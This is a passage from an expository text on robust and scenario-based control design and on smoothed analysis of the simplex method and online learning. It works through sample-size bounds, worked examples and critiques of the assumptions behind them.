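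Engineers rarely know p and q exactly. Suppose p can be anywhere between −27 and 7, and q anywhere between 3 and 37. A robust controller must keep the system stable for every pair of values in this box. The worst pair is p = 7 and q = 3, so any gain above 7/3 is enough.

Control theorists originally insisted on the worst case because of stability. Campi and Garatti recall in *Variable Robustness Control* that John Doyle and others had shown that the linear-quadratic-Gaussian regulator, a standard design of the time, had no stability margin. A small error in the model could therefore make the system unstable, and few engineers would accept even a small probability of that.

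### Why exact worst-case analysis is hard

The worst case is easy to see with two parameters, but with 20 there are about a million corners to check. The worst plant may not even be at a corner if the parameters affect the plant nonlinearly.

Some special cases remain easy. A larger plant is stable only if all the roots of a certain polynomial have negative real parts. Vladimir Kharitonov proved in 1978 that if each coefficient varies independently within its own interval, checking four polynomials is enough. In most real plants, however, one physical parameter affects several coefficients. An engineer can treat the coefficients as independent anyway, but this adds plants that cannot exist, and the controller may fail only on those.

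Several results of the 1990s showed that checking robustness exactly is computationally hard in general. Svatopluk Poljak and Jiří Rohn proved in 1993 that it is NP-hard to decide whether every matrix with entries in given intervals is invertible. In the same year Arkadi Nemirovski proved similar results about the stability of such matrices. In 1994 Richard Braatz and colleagues proved that it is also NP-hard to compute the structured singular value, a standard measure of robustness based on the smallest perturbation that makes a system unstable. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every instance of these problems in polynomial time. The problems are still tractable for many particular plants, and engineers can often compute a safe bound when they cannot compute the exact answer, but relying on that bound may lead them to reject good controllers.

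### Testing a controller on random plants

In 1996 Pramod Khargonekar and Ashok Tikku, and independently Roberto Tempo, Er-Wei Bai and Fabrizio Dabbene, proposed answering an easier question. Draw N plants at random from a distribution Q over the uncertain parameters and simulate the controller on each one. Suppose it never fails. If it failed on more than a share ε of all plants, each draw would miss the failures with probability below 1 − ε, and N independent draws would all miss them with probability below (1 − ε)^N. The engineer therefore needs enough draws to make this number at most β:

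(1 − ε)^N ≤ β, which is the same as N ≥ ln(1/β) / ln(1/(1 − ε)).

For ε = 0.01 and β = 0.001, the ratio is 6.908/0.01005 = 687.3, so 688 plants are enough. If the controller works on all of them, the engineer can conclude with 99.9% confidence that it works on at least 99% of plants.

The number of uncertain parameters does not appear in the formula, because the argument depends only on the total probability of failure. A plant needs 688 simulations whether it has two uncertain parameters or two thousand. The bound is small because it applies only when no simulation fails. To estimate the probability of failure to within one percentage point, whatever its value, the Chernoff bound N ≥ ln(2/β)/(2ε²) requires 38,005 simulations at the same confidence.

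The same reasoning applies to the largest loss in the sample. With 99.9% confidence, at most 1% of plants have a loss above the largest of 688 sampled losses, since this is false only if every draw misses the worst 1%. The largest sampled loss is therefore, with that confidence, an upper bound on the 99% quantile, though only a lower bound on the true maximum.

Bai, Tempo and Fu (1998) explain in *Worst-Case Properties of the Uniform Distribution and Randomized Algorithms for Robustness Analysis* that more samples do little to close that gap when there are many parameters. Suppose a plant has ten parameters, each scaled to a range of length 1, and the engineer wants a sample within 0.05 of the worst value of every parameter. The sample must fall in a box with sides of 0.1, which has a volume of one ten-billionth. The engineer would need about 69 billion draws for a 99.9% chance of hitting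 it.

*Scenario approach for minmax optimization with emphasis on the nonconvex case* (Assif, Chatterjee and Banavar, 2019) gives an example of how large the gap can be. The loss of the best design is −r², where r is the largest absolute value among n parameters, each drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The maximum loss is 0, when every parameter is zero. With 100 parameters, nearly every draw has at least one parameter close to −1 or 1, so the largest of 688 sampled losses is typically about −0.87. The statement about the quantile is still correct, because only about 0.1% of plants have a higher loss.

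Bai and colleagues illustrate the appeal of sampling with a plant that has four parameters, each between −0.5 and 0.5. A centred box that contains only stable plants must have sides shorter than 0.02, so the full box has more than 6.25 million times its volume. They drew 4,603 plants from the full box and found all of them stable, so with 99% confidence at most 0.1% of the full box is unstable.

The example makes the method look better than it is, though. After one corrects some apparent misprints, the polynomial factorises, and the plant fails to be stable only when the first parameter is exactly 0.01 or the second is exactly −0.01, which has probability zero. Some nearby plants are barely stable. The largest real part in the sample was −0.0000042, so if time is in seconds, a disturbance could take almost three days to shrink by two-thirds. An engineer who required a minimum speed of recovery,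 and not just stability, would have found many more failures.

### Choosing a controller from samples

The bound of 688 assumes that the engineer fixed the controller before drawing the plants. If the engineer also used those plants to choose the controller, the controller may do well on them and badly on others, much as a machine-learning model can overfit its training data.

Calafiore and Campi (2005), in *Uncertain Convex Programs*, gave a guarantee for this harder case, and they applied it to control in *The scenario approach to robust control design* (2006). The engineer draws N sets of parameters z₁, …, z_N, called scenarios, independently from Q and solves

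minimise over f and t: t, subject to L(f, zᵢ) ≤ t for i = 1, …, N.

This is the worst-case problem with "for all z in Z" replaced by "for the N scenarios". The loss must be convex in the controller's settings f for each fixed z, but it can depend on z in any way. Standard software can then find the best f and t. The remaining question is how often a new plant will have a loss above t.

The answer depends on how many scenarios actually determine the solution. A scenario is a support constraint if removing it would change the solution. Imagine two design variables and a region bounded by straight walls. The lowest point of the region is a corner where two walls meet, and removing any other wall leaves that point where it is. In general, a convex problem with d design variables has at most d support constraints, however many scenarios there are. (The threshold t counts as one of the d variables.)

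This gives a simple bound. Pick any d scenarios and compute the solution from them alone. If that solution fails on more than a share ε of plants, the other N − d scenarios all satisfy it with probability below (1 − ε)^(N − d). There are C(N, d) ways to pick d scenarios out of N, so the probability of ending up with a bad solution is at most

C(N, d) × (1 − ε)^(N − d).

Calafiore and Campi's earlier theory contained this bound. It is loose because it adds up the probabilities for every group of d scenarios as if each group were a separate chance of failure.

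Campi and Garatti (2008), in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, found the exact answer for problems that almost always have exactly d support constraints, which they call fully supported. Let V be the share of plants on which a solution fails. A given group of d scenarios supports the solution if the other N − d satisfy the solution computed from that group, which happens with probability (1 − V)^(N − d). Exactly one of the C(N, d) groups must be the supporting one, so

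C(N, d) × E[(1 − V)^(N − d)] = 1 for every N ≥ d,

where V refers to a solution computed from d scenarios alone. Only one distribution satisfies all these equations at once, namely Pr[V ≤ v] = v^d. Campi and Garatti then weight this distribution by the chance that the remaining scenarios agree, and obtain, for the solution of the full problem,

Pr[V > ε] = the sum, from i = 0 to d − 1, of C(N, i) × εⁱ × (1 − ε)^(N − i).

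The right-hand side is a binomial tail, the probability that fewer than d of N draws land in a region of probability ε. For all other convex problems, it is an upper bound. When d = 1, it equals (1 − ε)^N, the bound for testing a fixed controller.

The exact formula can give a useful guarantee when the earlier bound gives none. In one of Campi and Garatti's examples, the task is to find the narrowest band around a straight line that contains 1,650 random points. With d = 3, the exact formula gives a confidence of about 99.999% that the band will contain at least 99% of future points. The earlier bound gives a confidence of at least −4,740%.

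### How many scenarios

To find N from the binomial tail, one has to solve an equation numerically. Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, give a simpler condition that is always sufficient:

N ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/β) + d).

Suppose a controller has d = 10 design variables, and the engineer wants it to meet its threshold on 95% of plants with 99.9999% confidence. Then ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁶, and the condition gives 40 × (13.82 + 10) = 952.6, which rounds up to 953 scenarios. With the exact tail, 643 scenarios are enough.

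Raising the confidence level requires relatively few extra scenarios, because β appears inside a logarithm. Reducing β from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² raises the number of scenarios from 953 to 1,506. Reducing ε from 5% to 0.5% instead raises it from 953 to 9,527, because the number grows in proportion to 1/ε. Campi and colleagues therefore treat β as nearly irrelevant in practice and focus on the choice of ε.

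They apply the method to a compensator, which measures a random disturbance and tries to cancel its effect on the plant's output. The compensator has two gains, and the plant has four uncertain coefficients. The two gains and the threshold make d = 3, and setting ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻¹⁰ gives 5,206 scenarios. The solution keeps the output variance at or below 1.16 on at least 99% of plants. On the plant with the expected coefficients, the variance is about 0.12, whereas a compensator designed for that plant alone would reduce it to zero. With that specialised compensator, however, the variance exceeds 1.16 on some other plants.

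*Robust Model Predictive Control via Scenario Optimization* (2012) concerns controllers that repeatedly plan a short way ahead. It recommends deterministic methods over sampling when the problem is also convex in the uncertain parameters, especially if the application needs certainty. In such cases the worst plant is often at a corner of a small, known set, so there is little reason to accept a chance of failure.

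### More scenarios make the design more cautious

Unlike extra data in most statistical problems, extra scenarios change the goal of the design as well as adding information. For a fully supported problem, the solution fails on an average share d/(N + 1) of plants. With d = 10, this is about 1% for 953 scenarios and 0.01% for 100,000. An engineer who wanted a 95% guarantee but ran 100,000 simulations would therefore get close to a worst-case design and lose performance as a result.

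Assif and colleagues present Federico Ramponi's 2018 consistency theorem, under which the optimal threshold in a convex scenario problem converges, with probability one, to the optimal worst-case threshold as N grows. The theorem requires a distribution that gives some probability to every region of the parameter set, and a loss without isolated upward spikes. Otherwise the samples never include the worst plants, and the natural limit is the essential supremum. *Optimality conditions in control problems with random state constraints* (2023) mentions an example by Ramponi in which the scenario solutions do not converge to the robust solution for this reason.

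The theorem also needs a condition that keeps the designs from growing without bound. It holds automatically if the design variables must stay in a closed and bounded set. Suppose instead that a controller's gain K can be arbitrarily large. Its actuator has unknown effectiveness z, uniform between 0 and 1, and the error is 1 − Kz, or zero if this is negative. For any finite sample, a large enough gain brings every sampled error to zero, so the scenario threshold is always 0. But whatever the gain, some actuators are so weak that the error is almost 1. The worst-case threshold is therefore 1, and the scenario threshold does not approach it however many scenarios are drawn. The probabilistic guarantee still holds, since actuators weak enough to leave an error become rarer as the gain increases.

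Even when convergence holds, it can be slow. *Probabilistic guarantees on the objective value for the scenario approach* (2022) derives bounds on the true worst-case value by adding assumptions, such as a limit on how quickly the constraints can change.

### Discarding scenarios

To aim at a fixed failure level with a large sample, the engineer must ignore some scenarios. The best ones to ignore are hard to find, as in the mixed-integer programs of operations research, so Campi and Garatti use a greedy procedure in *Variable Robustness Control*. The procedure first solves the problem with all the scenarios. Only scenarios whose loss equals the current threshold can be keeping it from falling, so the procedure removes each of these separately, solves the problem again each time, and permanently discards the one whose removal lowers the threshold most. It then repeats the search with the remaining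 scenarios. The result is a list of designs with steadily lower thresholds and weaker guarantees, from which the engineer can choose.

The guarantee must allow for the fact that the engineer looked at the scenarios before deciding which to drop. The theory in *Chance-constrained optimization via randomization* covers solutions obtained after such eliminations. If the engineer discards k scenarios, and the solution violates all of them, the requirement is

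C(k + d − 1, k) × [the sum, from i = 0 to k + d − 1, of C(N, i) × εⁱ × (1 − ε)^(N − i)] ≤ β.

The longer sum allows for k more violations, and the factor in front accounts for the freedom to choose them. For d = 10, ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁶, an engineer with 643 scenarios can discard none, one with 1,300 can discard ten, and one with 10,000 can discard about 290, or 2.9%. As the sample grows, the share approaches 5%.

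Campi and Garatti show that it is wasteful to gain performance by the simpler method of shrinking the set of plants and solving the worst-case problem on what remains. Shrinking each side of a ten-dimensional box to 70% of its length leaves only 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%, of its volume. The plants that limit performance may fill a thin sliver that reaches far into the box, and discarding scenarios can remove the sliver without giving up the rest.

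### Which distribution?

The sample bounds hold for every distribution Q, but the failure rate they bound depends on Q, as it did for the hospitals. Engineers often know only a range for each parameter, and many then sample uniformly from the box formed by these ranges.

Bai and colleagues defend the choice of a uniform distribution with two theorems. The first assumes that the size of the failing set is known but its location is not, and that an adversary places the set where the chosen distribution gives it the most probability. The uniform distribution minimises this largest probability. The argument is close to circular because "size" means ordinary volume, which already weights all plants equally. If size meant probability under some other distribution, the same theorem would favour that distribution, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge.

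By their second theorem, among smooth distributions, the uniform one requires the fewest samples to come within a given tolerance of the maximum of every function that changes no faster than a given rate. This is a good reason to sample the box uniformly when one has no idea where the worst plant is, but it is not evidence of how often that plant will occur in use.

An earlier result by Ross Barmish and Constantino Lagoa gives the uniform distribution better support, but under strict conditions. The parameters must be independent, and each must have a distribution that is symmetric about its nominal value, with a density that never increases with distance from that value. The set of acceptable plants must also be convex and symmetric. Among such distributions, the uniform one gives the lowest probability of success, so an estimate based on it is conservative. Bai and colleagues caution that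 acceptable sets in control are generally not convex and symmetric.

A small example shows how much these conditions matter. Suppose a parameter ranges from −0.5 to 0.5 and a controller fails only when the parameter is between 0.02 and 0.06, so the acceptable set is not convex. The probability of failure is 4% under the uniform distribution but 7.4% under a triangular distribution that peaks at zero.

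Dependence between parameters can raise the probability of failure far more, as it did with the parcels. Suppose a controller works whenever the average of ten such parameters is within 0.4 of zero, a convex and symmetric condition. It fails on about one in 1.8 million plants if the parameters are independent and uniform, but on 20% of plants if a change in temperature moves all ten together.

### Can a worst-case design be riskier?

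A worst-case guarantee requires no probability distribution over the uncertain parameters, but it covers only an assumed set of their values. In *Risk Analysis in Robust Control*, Chen, Aravena and Zhou (2007) argue that this limitation makes worst-case designs less safe than they appear. They prove that, for a broad class of plants and controllers, some parameter value outside the assumed range makes the system unstable. A worst-case design may be riskier than a probabilistic one if plants outside the set are more likely than the failures that the probabilistic design accepts inside it.

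Their main example uses the plant from the start of this section. They give p a normal distribution with mean −10 and standard deviation 10, and q an independent normal distribution with mean 20 and standard deviation 5. The box with p from −27 to 7 and q from 3 to 37 then contains 91% of the probability. One controller reacts with a lag, setting u = −v, where v changes at the rate 30x − 10v. It is stable when p < 10 and p < 3q, so it is stable throughout the box. The other is the simple controller with gain 2, which is unstable in a corner that makes up 0.02% of the box. Yet over the full distribution, the lagging controller is unstable with probability 2.3%, which is 112 times the probability for the simple one.

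The calculation is correct, but it compares two kinds of controller as well as two kinds of guarantee. The lagging controller fails whenever p is 10 or more, however strong the input, and this accounts for nearly all of its risk. Simple controllers with a higher gain have no such limit, and many of them pass the worst-case test:

| Controller | Stable on the whole box? | Probability of instability |
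|---|---|---|
| Lagging controller | yes | 2.3% |
| Simple, gain 2 | no | 0.020% |
| Simple, gain 2.5 | yes | 0.009% |
| Simple, gain 8 | yes | 0.002% |

A simple controller has the lowest probability of instability here when its gain is 8. At that gain it also remains stable on a larger box than the lagging controller does, so an engineer comparing worst-case margins would choose it too. In the paper's second example, where the reported ratio is 22,000, a simple controller with a gain of 40 also passes the worst-case test and is slightly safer than the paper's probabilistic design. The examples show that passing a worst-case test on a box is a poor measure of risk if nobody has checked what happens outside the box, but they do not show that designing for the worst case leads to more risk.

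The companion paper *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis* (2007) says that engineers usually have little idea how much probability their uncertainty set covers. Calafiore and Dabbene warn that, for the same reason, a worst-case design may create a "false" belief of safety.

But random sampling does not remove the problem, because an engineer who draws 688 plants from inside the box learns nothing about the 9% of plants outside it. Chen and colleagues can assess those plants only because they assume a normal distribution that extends beyond the box, and their figures depend heavily on that distribution. If the standard deviation of p were 15 instead of 10, the simple controller with gain 2 would be unstable with probability 0.28%, about 14 times the original probability.

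### Non-convex problems and learned controllers

The scenario bounds depend on the number of design variables, d, and they hold only for convex problems. Suppose a design has one variable, a frequency ω of at least 1,000, and the constraint is that sin(ωz) must not be negative, with z uniform between 0 and 1. For almost any finite sample, some ω satisfies every sampled constraint, because the engineer can raise ω until all the sines are positive at once. Yet every such ω violates the constraint for about half of all z, while the convex formula with d = 1 would give a tiny failure level. The formula also does not apply to a controller that learns by adjusting a neural network's weights, because the network's loss is not convex in those weights.

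Bounds from statistical learning theory cover many non-convex problems, but Grammatico, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *A scenario approach for non-convex control design*, describe these bounds as conservative and requiring many samples. Another approach solves the problem first and then bases the guarantee on how many scenarios the solution depends on. Assif and colleagues point out that the engineer then cannot choose the sample size in advance to reach a given accuracy. They derive guarantees that are available in advance for a large class of non-convex problems.

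Recent work applies the scenario approach to non-convex problems. In *A Scenario Approach to the Robustness of Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems*, Peng, Chen and Johansson (2025) study problems whose objective is neither convex in the designer's variables nor concave in the adversary's. When the sets of allowed strategies are convex, they prove a guarantee for approximately stationary points, where small changes no longer help much. This suits algorithms that cannot find a global optimum. When those sets are not convex, they find a basic obstacle to a tight bound and prove a looser one for a global solution. *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (2026) covers non-convex problems in which the uncertainty enters the constraints as an added term.

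Other researchers have reduced the need for an explicit model. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) applies the scenario approach to controllers that plan from recorded data. *Online Complexity Estimation for Repetitive Scenario Design* (2025) presents a method for solving a series of similar problems, which learns from earlier solutions how many scenarios the next problem needs. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025) uses scenario optimisation to certify systems with unknown internal workings. A certificate for one step does not by itself cover a long run. If each step can fail with probability 0.1%, a run of 100 steps can fail with probability up to 10%.

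The oldest bound is often the most useful for a controller that has already been trained. An engineer can train a neural network in any way, freeze it, and test it on 688 new plants drawn from Q. If it never fails, the engineer can be 99.9% confident that it works on at least 99% of plants drawn from Q, regardless of the number of weights or the shape of the loss. This guarantee no longer holds if the engineer retrains the network after a failure and reuses the same plants. To choose any passing network from 1,000 frozen candidates, the engineer can divide β by 1,000, which makes the guarantee hold for all of them at once and raises the number of test plants only from 688 to 1,375.

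## Smoothed analysis of algorithms, from 2001

Computer scientists usually judge an algorithm by its worst case, the largest number of steps it takes on any input of a given size. This standard is misleading for the simplex method, which George Dantzig invented in 1947 to solve linear programs. A linear program is the problem of maximising a weighted sum of variables subject to linear constraints.

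Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Discover the Optimal Way To Optimize* (2025) illustrates the problem using the example of a company that makes *a* armoires, *b* beds and *c* chairs, for a profit proportional to 3*a* + 2*b* + *c*. Suppose it can make at most 50 pieces a month, including at most 20 armoires and 24 chairs. The possible plans form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and at least one of its corners is optimal. The simplex method walks along the edges from corner to corner, always to a higher profit. Starting from no production, it can move to 20 armoires (a profit of 60) and then add 30 beds (120), where no edge leads to a higher profit.

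Bach and Huiberts note in *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* (2025) that the number of steps the simplex method takes in practice grows roughly in proportion to the size of the problem. But in 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty published examples on which it grows exponentially. The smallest is a squashed square, where x₁ lies between 0 and 1, x₂ lies between x₁/4 and 1 − x₁/4, and the goal is to maximise x₂. At the corners x₂ equals 0, 1/4, 3/4 and 1, and a path along the edges can climb through all four. Adding variables in the same way gives a squashed cube in d dimensions with a climbing path through all 2^d corners. Klee and Minty proved that a standard rule for choosing edges can follow such a path. With 50 variables and only 100 constraints, the path has more than 10¹⁵ steps, which would take 36 years at a million steps a second.

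Researchers later found similar examples for almost every major rule. Others, beginning with Karl Heinz Borgwardt in 1977, proved that the method is fast on average when the constraints are random. But real linear programs have structure that random ones lack, and the survey *Optimization in Theory and Practice* (2025) concludes that these averages have little relevance to practice.

### Between the worst case and the average

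Spielman and Teng (2008), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, which they first presented at a conference in 2001, proposed a measure between the two. An adversary chooses any input x, and nature then adds a little random noise. If T is the running time, the smoothed complexity is

maximum over x of E[T(x + σ‖x‖g)],

where g is a list of independent standard normal variables, ‖x‖ is the magnitude of the input and σ sets the relative size of the noise. The expected value is over the noise alone.

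At σ = 0 there is no noise, and the formula gives the worst case. When σ is very large, the noise outweighs the adversary's choice and the formula gives an average case. Bach and Huiberts calculate that, if each constraint's coefficients form a vector of length at most 1, a constraint contains more noise than structure once σ exceeds 1/√d. This threshold is 0.14 for d = 50 variables and 0.01 for d = 10,000, so the interesting cases have small σ.

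Suppose an input is a single number, and an algorithm takes one second except on an interval one-millionth wide, where it takes a million seconds. Without noise, the adversary chooses an input in that interval. With normal noise of standard deviation 0.01, the adversary does best by aiming at the interval's centre, and the input lands inside with probability 0.004%. The expected time is then about 41 seconds. It falls to 5 seconds if the standard deviation is 0.1, and rises to about 383,000 seconds if it is one-millionth. Noise smooths the graph of the running time, and the smoothed complexity is the height of the highest peak left in the graph. The method is named after this effect, as Spielman and Teng explain in a shorter paper also called *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*.

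An algorithm has polynomial smoothed complexity if this peak is at most a polynomial in the input size and 1/σ. Spielman and Teng considered requiring a polynomial in log(1/σ) instead, but found this too close to a worst-case requirement, because such an algorithm could finish in polynomial time even with noise too small to affect the answer. They also observed that the known bad examples remain bad under exponentially small noise.

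### Counting the corners of a shadow

Spielman and Teng studied a version of the simplex method that uses the shadow vertex rule. It starts at a corner of the feasible polytope that is optimal for some other objective and gradually turns that objective into the real one, moving to a neighbouring corner whenever the current one stops being optimal. Projecting the polytope onto the plane that contains both objectives gives a polygon, called the shadow. Every corner the method visits projects to a corner of the shadow, so the number of steps is at most the number of the shadow's corners.

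The exterior angles of a polygon add up to 360 degrees, so a polygon whose exterior angles are all at least one degree has at most 360 corners. A shadow can therefore have exponentially many corners only if most are almost flat. Such corners occur only when the polytope's constraints line up very precisely, which random noise tends to prevent. Spielman and Teng proved that the expected number of corners of the shadow is polynomial in d, 1/σ and the number of constraints n.

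This proof requires a plane chosen before the noise, but the algorithm has to find its starting corner on the perturbed polytope, so its plane depends on the noise. Spielman and Teng therefore split the noise into a larger part and a much smaller one. They let the larger part determine the plane, showed that the smaller part was unlikely to change it much, and used only the smaller part's randomness to count corners. This weakened their result, because their bound on the shadow's size grows as σ⁻⁶ and they had to apply it to noise of order σ⁵, which gives σ⁻³⁰.

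The full bound was of order σ⁻³⁰d⁵⁵n⁸⁶. For 100 constraints, n⁸⁶ alone is 10¹⁷², whereas a polytope with 50 variables and 100 constraints has at most about 10²⁹ corners. The bound is therefore not useful for a problem of that size, but the theorem was important because it showed that growth under noise is polynomial.

Amit Deshpande and Spielman (2005) and Roman Vershynin (2009) improved the bound on the shadow. *A friendly smoothed analysis of the simplex method* (Dadush and Huiberts, 2020) and *Upper and Lower Bounds on the Smoothed Complexity of the Simplex Method* (Huiberts, Lee and Zhang, 2025) improved it further. The table gives the leading term of each bound for small σ.

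| Work | Bound on corners of the shadow | Factor due to noise at σ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Spielman and Teng | σ⁻⁶ d³ n | 10¹² |
| Deshpande and Spielman | σ⁻² d n² log n | 10,000 |
| Vershynin | σ⁻⁴ d³ | 10⁸ |
| Dadush and Huiberts | σ⁻² d² (log n)^(1/2) | 10,000 |
| Huiberts and colleagues | σ^(−3/2) d^(13/4) (log n)^(7/4) | 1,000 |
| Bach and Huiberts | σ^(−1/2) d^(11/4) (log n)^(7/4) | 10 |

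Bach and Huiberts obtained the last bound by changing the algorithm to choose one of its two objectives at random. Earlier versions fixed both objectives and relied only on noise in the constraints to keep the plane spanned by the objectives from aligning badly with the polytope.

A simplified version of their argument shows where the square root comes from. They use the noise to prove that most neighbouring corners on the path differ in height, measured along the current objective, by at least some h proportional to σ. For any length ρ, a shadow with perimeter P has at most P/ρ edges longer than ρ. At the end of a shorter edge, the polygon must turn by an angle of at least about h/ρ, so there are at most about 2πρ/h such corners. The sum of these two bounds is smallest when ρ is proportional to √h, which makes the sum proportional to 1/√h, and so to σ^(−1/2).

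Bach and Huiberts prove that no simplex method can have a better dependence on σ, apart from logarithmic factors, unless its bound grows faster with n. Their proof uses a polytope that is almost a round ball, with edges so short that even the shortest path from bottom to top has a number of steps roughly proportional to σ^(−1/2). The construction needs (4/σ)^d constraints, about 10²⁶ for ten variables and σ = 0.01, and they caution that it does not indicate performance in practice.

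The best bound is still far above the number of steps seen in practice. For 50 variables, 100 constraints and σ = 0.01, its leading term is about 7 million steps before constant factors, while practical experience suggests at most a few hundred. Huiberts told Quanta Magazine that growth in proportion to the number of constraints is the "North Star" of this research, but that reaching it would require a completely new strategy.

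### Relaxing an analysis or an objective

A chance constraint changes the planner's problem by allowing the chosen plan to fail with probability up to ε. Spielman and Teng changed only the analysis of the simplex method, which still returns an optimal solution that satisfies every constraint of the linear program it receives. For example, if a company uses the simplex method to compute one of Bertsimas and Sim's budgeted plans, the plan keeps its worst-case guarantee even though the guarantee on computing time is probabilistic.

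In an ordinary chance constraint, all the uncertain conditions come from a distribution Q, whereas in smoothed analysis an adversary who knows the algorithm and the size of the noise chooses the input, and controls everything about it except the noise. Smoothed analysis is therefore mathematically closer to distributionally robust optimisation, because the smoothed complexity is the largest expected running time over a family of normal distributions, one centred on each possible input.

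Smoothed complexity is also an average over the noise, so unlike a quantile it reflects the length of rare delays. A bound on this average still gives a high-probability bound, by Markov's inequality. If the smoothed complexity is m, then for every input x that the adversary might choose,

Pr over the noise [T < m/ε] ≥ 1 − ε.

An algorithm with a smoothed complexity of 1,000 steps thus finishes in fewer than 100,000 steps with probability at least 99%. This probability is over the noise around each input, so it does not mean that 99% of a company's linear programs will be quick to solve unless those programs contain such noise.

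A bound on running time that holds with high probability does not imply a bound on the expected running time. If the chance of taking more than t steps is 1/t, the algorithm finishes within 100 steps 99% of the time, but its expected number of steps is infinite. Avrim Blum and John Dunagan therefore used a weaker definition, based on probabilities instead of expected values, to analyze the perceptron, an early algorithm for training linear classifiers.

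One can also prove a high-probability bound directly. Friedlander (2026), in *Smoothed analysis of stability radii for the assignment problem*, considers the cheapest way to assign n workers to n jobs. The stability radius measures how far the costs can change before the best assignment might change. Whatever costs an adversary chooses, after normal noise of standard deviation at least σ is added, the radius is at least of order σ/(n√(log n)) with any fixed probability below one. When the noise is the same in every direction, the worst choice is to give every assignment the same total cost.

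### Learning from a smoothed adversary

Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2020), in *Smoothed Analysis of Online and Differentially Private Learning*, applied smoothed analysis to online learning. In each of T rounds, an adversary presents an input, and the learner predicts its label and then sees the correct one. The learner's regret is its number of mistakes minus the number made by the best single model in a class, chosen in hindsight. Learning succeeds if the regret grows more slowly than T.

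A threshold function on the interval from 0 to 1 has a cut-off a and labels inputs 1 if they are at or above a and 0 if they are below it. The adversary first presents 0.5 and picks the correct label by tossing a coin. If the label is 1, the cut-off is at most 0.5, so the adversary presents 0.25 next. If the label is 0, it presents 0.75. The adversary keeps presenting the midpoint of the remaining interval and tossing a coin for the label, so any learner is wrong half the time on average, while some threshold fits every label so far. Over 10,000 rounds, the expected regret is 5,000.

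Thresholds are easy to learn from independent examples because their VC dimension is 1. Against an unrestricted adversary, learnability depends on the Littlestone dimension, the largest number of successive mistakes that the adversary can force on any deterministic learner while some model in the class remains right throughout. This dimension is infinite for thresholds, but the adversary needs unlimited precision because the interval of remaining thresholds halves in every round.

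In each round, a smoothed adversary chooses a distribution whose density is at most 1/σ times the uniform density, and the input is drawn at random from it. Here σ is a number between 0 and 1 and no longer a standard deviation. At σ = 1 the adversary must use the uniform distribution. The density bound limits how precisely the adversary can place the input, because an interval of width w has probability at most w/σ. With σ = 0.01, an interval of width 0.0001 contains the next input with probability at most 1%.

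The second definition of CVaR uses this same cap on the density. If Q is uniform and the model and labels are fixed, the largest expected loss the adversary can cause in one round is the model's CVaR at level 1 − σ.

The cap lets the learner replace the infinite class with a finite grid. With T = 10,000, σ = 0.01 and a grid of N = 1,000,000 evenly spaced thresholds, the standard Hedge algorithm has an expected regret of at most √(T ln(N)/2), or about 263, against the best threshold on the grid. Hedge gives more weight to models that have made fewer mistakes. The best threshold overall may lie between two grid points, but each gap receives an input with probability at most 1/10,000 per round, and even the fullest gap is expected to contain fewer than ten inputs. The total expected regret is therefore below 275, compared with 5,000 against the unrestricted adversary.

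More complicated classes are harder to handle because the adversary can choose each distribution after seeing earlier inputs and predictions, so the inputs are not independent. *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty, 2021) solved this by comparing the inputs with a larger set of independent points. Suppose k uniform points are drawn in each round, and each is accepted with probability σ times the ratio of the adversary's density to the uniform density at that point. Each point then has an overall probability σ of being accepted, and an accepted point has exactly the adversary's distribution. All k points are rejected with probability (1 − σ)^k. For T = 10,000 rounds and σ = 0.01, drawing 1,604 points per round gives a 99.9% probability that every round has an accepted point. The adversary's inputs then all lie within a set of about 16 million independent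 uniform points, to which standard methods apply.

For a class of VC dimension D, the resulting regret is of order √(T·D·ln(T/(Dσ))), plus a smaller term and up to further logarithmic factors. The paper also gives a nearly matching lower bound. Regret thus depends on σ only through a logarithm, whereas the bounds for the simplex method contain a power of 1/σ.

The learner chooses its grid with the smoothed adversary in mind, so this is not purely a relaxed analysis. *Online Learning* (2011), which had already studied smoothed thresholds, makes a similar distinction by analysing the game between learner and adversary instead of the complexity of one given algorithm. Even with the relaxation, regret includes the mistakes made in every round.

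The bound also depends on the reference distribution. An evenly spaced grid suits a uniform distribution but would be too coarse if inputs could cluster tightly around 0.3. *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* (2025) allows any reference distribution in its definition and notes that it matters whether the learner knows the distribution.

### Do real inputs contain this noise?

Spielman and Teng argued that most real data are noisy, so an algorithm with low smoothed complexity should work well in practice. Bach, Black and colleagues dispute this for linear programs in *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (2025). In most practical problems, fewer than 0.1% of the coefficients are non-zero because each constraint involves only a few variables, but Gaussian noise makes every coefficient non-zero. Spielman and Teng had suggested perturbing only the non-zero entries, but Bach and colleagues show that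 this can fail. With one common pivot rule, the simplex method takes an exponentially long path on the Klee–Minty cube even when each non-zero entry receives small noise of constant size.

Their other evidence concerns the noise. Software manuals advise users to enter coefficients as precisely as possible because rounding can slow a solver down, whereas the smoothed bounds improve as noise increases. In a standard test problem called PILOT4, independent changes of 0.1% to the untidy-looking coefficients of one constraint make the original solution violate that constraint by 150% on average. The coefficients are probably related in ways that independent noise destroys. As with the parcels, assuming independence can matter more than the shape of the distribution. The noise need not be Gaussian, since Dadush and Huiberts's earlier analysis also covers Laplace noise, which has heavier tails.

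One reply is that the theorem describes where bad inputs lie, so the noise need not model real data. In an interview for the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *What is smoothed analysis?*, Spielman explains that around any input, most of the others are not pathological. Teng's image is that nobody could build a bad example while wearing boxing gloves. This explains why bad examples are hard to construct, but it does not show that real inputs avoid them, because real inputs are not random draws from a neighbourhood. The sparse linear programs that companies solve have probability zero under Gaussian noise, just as the Klee–Minty cubes do.

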